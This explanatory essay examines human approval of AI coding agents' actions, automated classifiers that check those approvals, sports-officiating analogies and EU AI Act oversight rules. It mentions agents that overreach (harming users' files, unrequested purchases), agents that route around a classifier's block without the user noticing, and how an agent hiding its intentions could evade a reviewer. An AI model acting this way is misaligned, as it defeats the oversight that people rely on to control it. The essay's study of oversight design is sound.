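Fatigue seems to explain part of the result. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that routine requests use up. On this view, a system that needs approval for five actions a day may protect its user better than one that needs approval for 500.

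Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described how time pressure, fatigue or too much information led them to give up reading records of what their agents had done.

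People may still supervise agents in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently do push back when a question seems worth answering.

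### Where a machine already overrules the person

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded mainly by taking routine approvals away from people, as Wimbledon took line calls away from its line judges. In August 2026 Anthropic made its classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. OpenAI had introduced a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use of Codex. Codex took 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage it can do. An automated reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, a person would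 have had to decide all 720.

A few features do overrule a person. Some Claude Code users write rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance. When the classifier is on, the software sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and the classifier judges those commands one by one. Organisations can also list actions that the classifier must block even if a user asks for them. But users can switch to another mode, so the classifier has less authority than Hawk-Eye.

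Machines also review code that people submit, much of it now written with AI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that there is now too much code for people to check thoroughly. OpenAI's code reviewer handles more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Authors can ignore the reviewer's comments. Inside OpenAI, they change their code in response to 52.7% of them.

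OpenAI has also compared its action reviewer with human decisions, and the reviewer agreed with 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues count the other 0.9% as needless friction caused by the reviewer, but a manager checking the staff might see possible human mistakes. Someone would have to make a separate judgment of each action to find out which it was.

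### What carries over from tennis and baseball

Hawk-Eye could reverse both "in" and "out" calls, but a check that runs only after an overseer approves an action can't catch needless blocks. This kind of review therefore changes the consequences only of mistaken approvals.

The cost model used for line calls gives the likely effect. An overseer should approve an action when the chance that it is harmful is below

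C_block ÷ (C_block + C_approve),

where C_block is the personal cost of a needless block and C_approve that of a mistaken approval. Suppose these are 1 and 9, so that the overseer approves anything less than 10% likely to be harmful. Now add a check that catches 30% of mistaken approvals. If a caught mistake costs the overseer nothing, C_approve falls to 6.3 and the limit rises to about 14%. If being reversed is twice as unpleasant as a mistake that stands, C_approve rises to 11.7 and the limit falls to about 8%. The same check can make an overseer more permissive or more cautious.

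If the check acts before the command runs, reversing an approval is usually much easier than reversing an "out" call in tennis, because the agent can try something else. It is more like correcting the count in baseball. Overseers therefore have less reason to fear a reversal than tennis officials did, and more reason to approve doubtful actions. This reasoning does not apply if the check runs only after the agent has done something like delete a database.

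Tennis officials and the crowd saw each reversal on a screen. But when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the explanation and often finds another route by itself. A user who doesn't notice the block cannot be embarrassed by it or learn from it.

In sport, the players choose which calls to challenge, and they have a strong interest in finding mistakes that hurt them. With coding agents, the software's designers and the overseers decide what the machine checks. Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check by the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous instructions, found that the system missed more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because of those unchecked edits.

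Unlike tennis umpires, who could not turn off Hawk-Eye, people who oversee AI systems can also opt out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule approving certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing how people decide when a machine shares the work. In its experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on all 18. In another group, a model had already allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.

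The first group approved 40.3% of those seven actions, and the second approved 46.1%. An attentive overseer might have treated a referral as a warning and approved fewer. But the difference could easily be due to chance. It would be only about 1.4 times its standard error if every decision were independent, and decisions by the same person are not independent. The model also acted before the participants did, so no participant faced the prospect of being reversed.

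A third group wrote its own rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. These participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Their overall blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything. They may have felt already protected by their rules, a kind of safety-net effect, but Yan did not test this explanation. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because later recruits all joined the third group.

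### When a check leaves more harm than before

An invented example shows how much the overseer's response can matter. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. Without a machine check, the overseer wrongly approves 10 harmful actions and needlessly blocks 20 harmless ones. The organisation then adds a machine that catches 30% of the wrong approvals.

| Invented case | Harmful actions approved | Caught by the check | Harmful actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
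|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Check, same decisions | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Check, less care | 15 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 20 |
| Check, more caution | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 60 |

The organisation expects three fewer harmful actions to run. If the overseer relaxes and wrongly approves 15, slightly more harmful actions run than without the check. The check does more harm than good once wrong approvals rise by more than 43%. In general, this threshold is η ÷ (1 − η), where η is the correction fraction.

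A stronger check can offset much more carelessness. If it catches 88% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's test implies, only about six of the 50 would run even if the overseer approved them all. The safety-net effect is therefore mainly a danger when the check is weak, or when it is strong on clearly dangerous commands but weak on ambiguous ones. The danger also depends on which mistakes the overseer adds. If the five extra ones are so obvious that the machine catches four, eight harmful actions run in total, which is still fewer than with no check.

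The last row of the table describes an overseer who dislikes being reversed. In this invented case, wrong approvals fall to eight, but needless blocks triple to 60. The check examines only approvals, so it would look like a complete success from its records. David Almog, one of the tennis researchers, gave a similar example to Kellogg Insight, in which a bail judge might release fewer people if an algorithm could overturn those releases.

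With the check, 4.4 fewer harmful actions run than without it, but there are 40 more needless blocks. The check is worthwhile if a harmful action is at least nine times as bad as a needless block. The overseer's extra caution is harder to justify. By itself it prevents only 1.4 harmful actions, so a harmful action would have to be about 29 times as bad as a needless block. A deleted database could easily be that bad, but a badly formatted email would not be.

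### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

In sport, everyone can agree on what counts as a correct call, if necessary by letting the machine's answer define it. For an agent's action, there is often no agreed correct answer. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants who decided everything let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach in the study because nobody had asked for the call, though many travellers would be glad of it. Baseball umpires who moved towards the machine's strike zone became more accurate by definition. Overseers might adopt a machine's idea of what the user wants just as readily, and shift their thresholds as much as the umpires did, with a smaller gain in accuracy.

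The machine checking an overseer also makes more mistakes than Hawk-Eye. In earlier tests, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous. With those error rates, the classifier would block 83 of them and also block about 400 safe actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. Overseers who saw this would probably care less about being reversed than tennis officials did, and adjust less after each reversal. Some would try to avoid the check.

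Cameras and human eyes misjudge a fast ball for different reasons. An agent and its checker may make mistakes for much more similar reasons, especially if both use models from the same company. The 1,053 test commands give a hint of how such overlap works, although they compare people with the classifier rather than an agent with its checker. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would be expected to catch about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six.

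Anthropic tries to keep its checker independent by hiding the agent's messages from it, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, since such an agent could make a request that looks harmless. If the agent and checker do share blind spots, an overseer who became less careful would cause more damage than in tennis, because the checker would be least likely to catch the actions the agent got wrong.

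Tennis and baseball umpires face close calls in every match, but someone overseeing an AI system may approve hundreds of harmless actions before a dangerous one appears. The overseer therefore has little practice, few corrections to learn from and good reason to expect the next action to be harmless. Inattention is likely to be a bigger problem for overseers than it was for umpires.

A decline in overseers' judgment would also be harder to detect. Suppose a check raised the share of harmful actions that overseers approve from 20% to 30%. A study would need about 290 harmful actions in each group to have a good chance of finding the difference. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, that means about 290,000 decisions per group, and a single disaster could still outweigh everything the study measured.

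Corrections at work are usually private, which removes the embarrassment of being overruled on a stadium screen. Overseers should therefore be less inclined to block actions just to avoid a reversal, and more inclined to rely on the check. Private corrections can still affect behavior, as baseball umpires seem to have responded to a change in their private grading in 2025. An employer who records reversals and uses them in pay reviews could easily bring back the fear of being overruled.

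### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the companies that develop these systems to make effective oversight possible. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

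They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the provider, while the bias arises in the organisation using the system, where workload and motivation also contribute to it. Awareness may not help much, since Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

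These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An ordinary coding assistant would not normally be high-risk, so most of the approvals described above fall outside Article 14. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that guidelines on meeting the high-risk obligations were still to come.

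Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention a machine that checks the overseer. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The article sets no method for measuring either person's accuracy.

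Two other provisions could affect a machine that checks overseers. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the AI system's output. A check that stops a mistaken approval seems compatible with this requirement, but one that lets an action go ahead after the overseer has refused it would be hard to reconcile with it. Annex III, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. A machine that graded employed overseers could therefore fall under Article 14 and need its own human overseer.

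### Designing a check on overseers

The simplest improvement is to record the overseer's first decision before the machine acts, along with what the overseer saw and how long they took. The tennis and minor-league studies lacked such a record. Storing the logs costs little, but they may hold private code or passwords and need protection. The strongest objection is that people change their behaviour when someone can inspect how they decide, as the freelancers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see them taking advice. Keeping the logs out of performance reviews would reduce this risk, but only if overseers believed the logs wouldn't be used there.

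An organisation could find both needless blocks and wrong approvals by having experts re-examine a random sample of each. The main drawback is the time this takes, and the experts would find many more mistakes by reviewing blocks than by reviewing the same number of approvals. In the invented example without a check, the overseer blocks 60 actions, 20 of them needlessly, so a sample of 30 should contain about ten mistakes. But only 10 of the 940 approvals are wrong, so a sample of 47 would contain 0.5 mistakes on average. The strongest objection to random checks is therefore that they could miss the rare wrong approval that matters most. Sampling risky approvals more heavily would help, if the organisation recorded each approval's chance of being selected and allowed for it when calculating error rates.

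Real harms are rare, but overseers can still be tested with planted cases whose answers are known. Anthropic did this once with each tester by swapping commands, and an employer could do it continually. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of test with a checklist that an auditor uses to confirm that overseers have training and a stop button. The checklist is cheaper, since tests take time, money and expertise in research methods, but it may not reveal whether anyone catches errors.

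An overseer who handles 100 requests a day, with one test in every 500 requests, would face about 50 tests a year. That is enough to estimate a 14% detection rate with a standard error of about five percentage points. The strongest objection is that overseers may learn to recognise the tests and catch them without getting any better at catching real dangers. Tests also cannot cover kinds of harm that their designers have not thought of.

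Periods of unaided work would show whether overseers had lost skill or come to rely on the check. In the invented example, three more harmful actions would run for every 1,000 left unchecked, even if the overseer's decisions stayed the same. The strongest objection is that removing a machine that catches 89% of dangerous commands to observe people who catch 14% is hard to justify. Simulated actions would avoid the danger, though people may take more or less care when they know nothing is at stake. The machine could also stay on but show its verdict only after the overseer had decided. This would keep overseers in practice but wouldn't show what they would do without the machine.

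Evidence from sport tentatively favours telling overseers about reversals in regular private reports that cover correct decisions and needless blocks as well as wrong approvals. Private verdicts on every pitch may have helped baseball umpires improve for years, while single public reversals had no detectable effect by the next game. The reports should also give reasons. In research by Rahman, cited by Lee and colleagues, workers facing opaque algorithmic ratings experimented with ways to raise their scores or cut back their activity on the platform.

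Reports take time to prepare and read, and overseers who have already given up on reading logs may ignore them. The strongest objection to private reports is that overseers may take less care before the machine steps in if nobody else learns of a reversal and it has no consequences. Publishing reversals would add pressure, but it could also push overseers towards blocking harmless actions. An organisation could try private and published reports on randomly chosen teams and compare their first decisions, counting needless blocks as well as wrong approvals.
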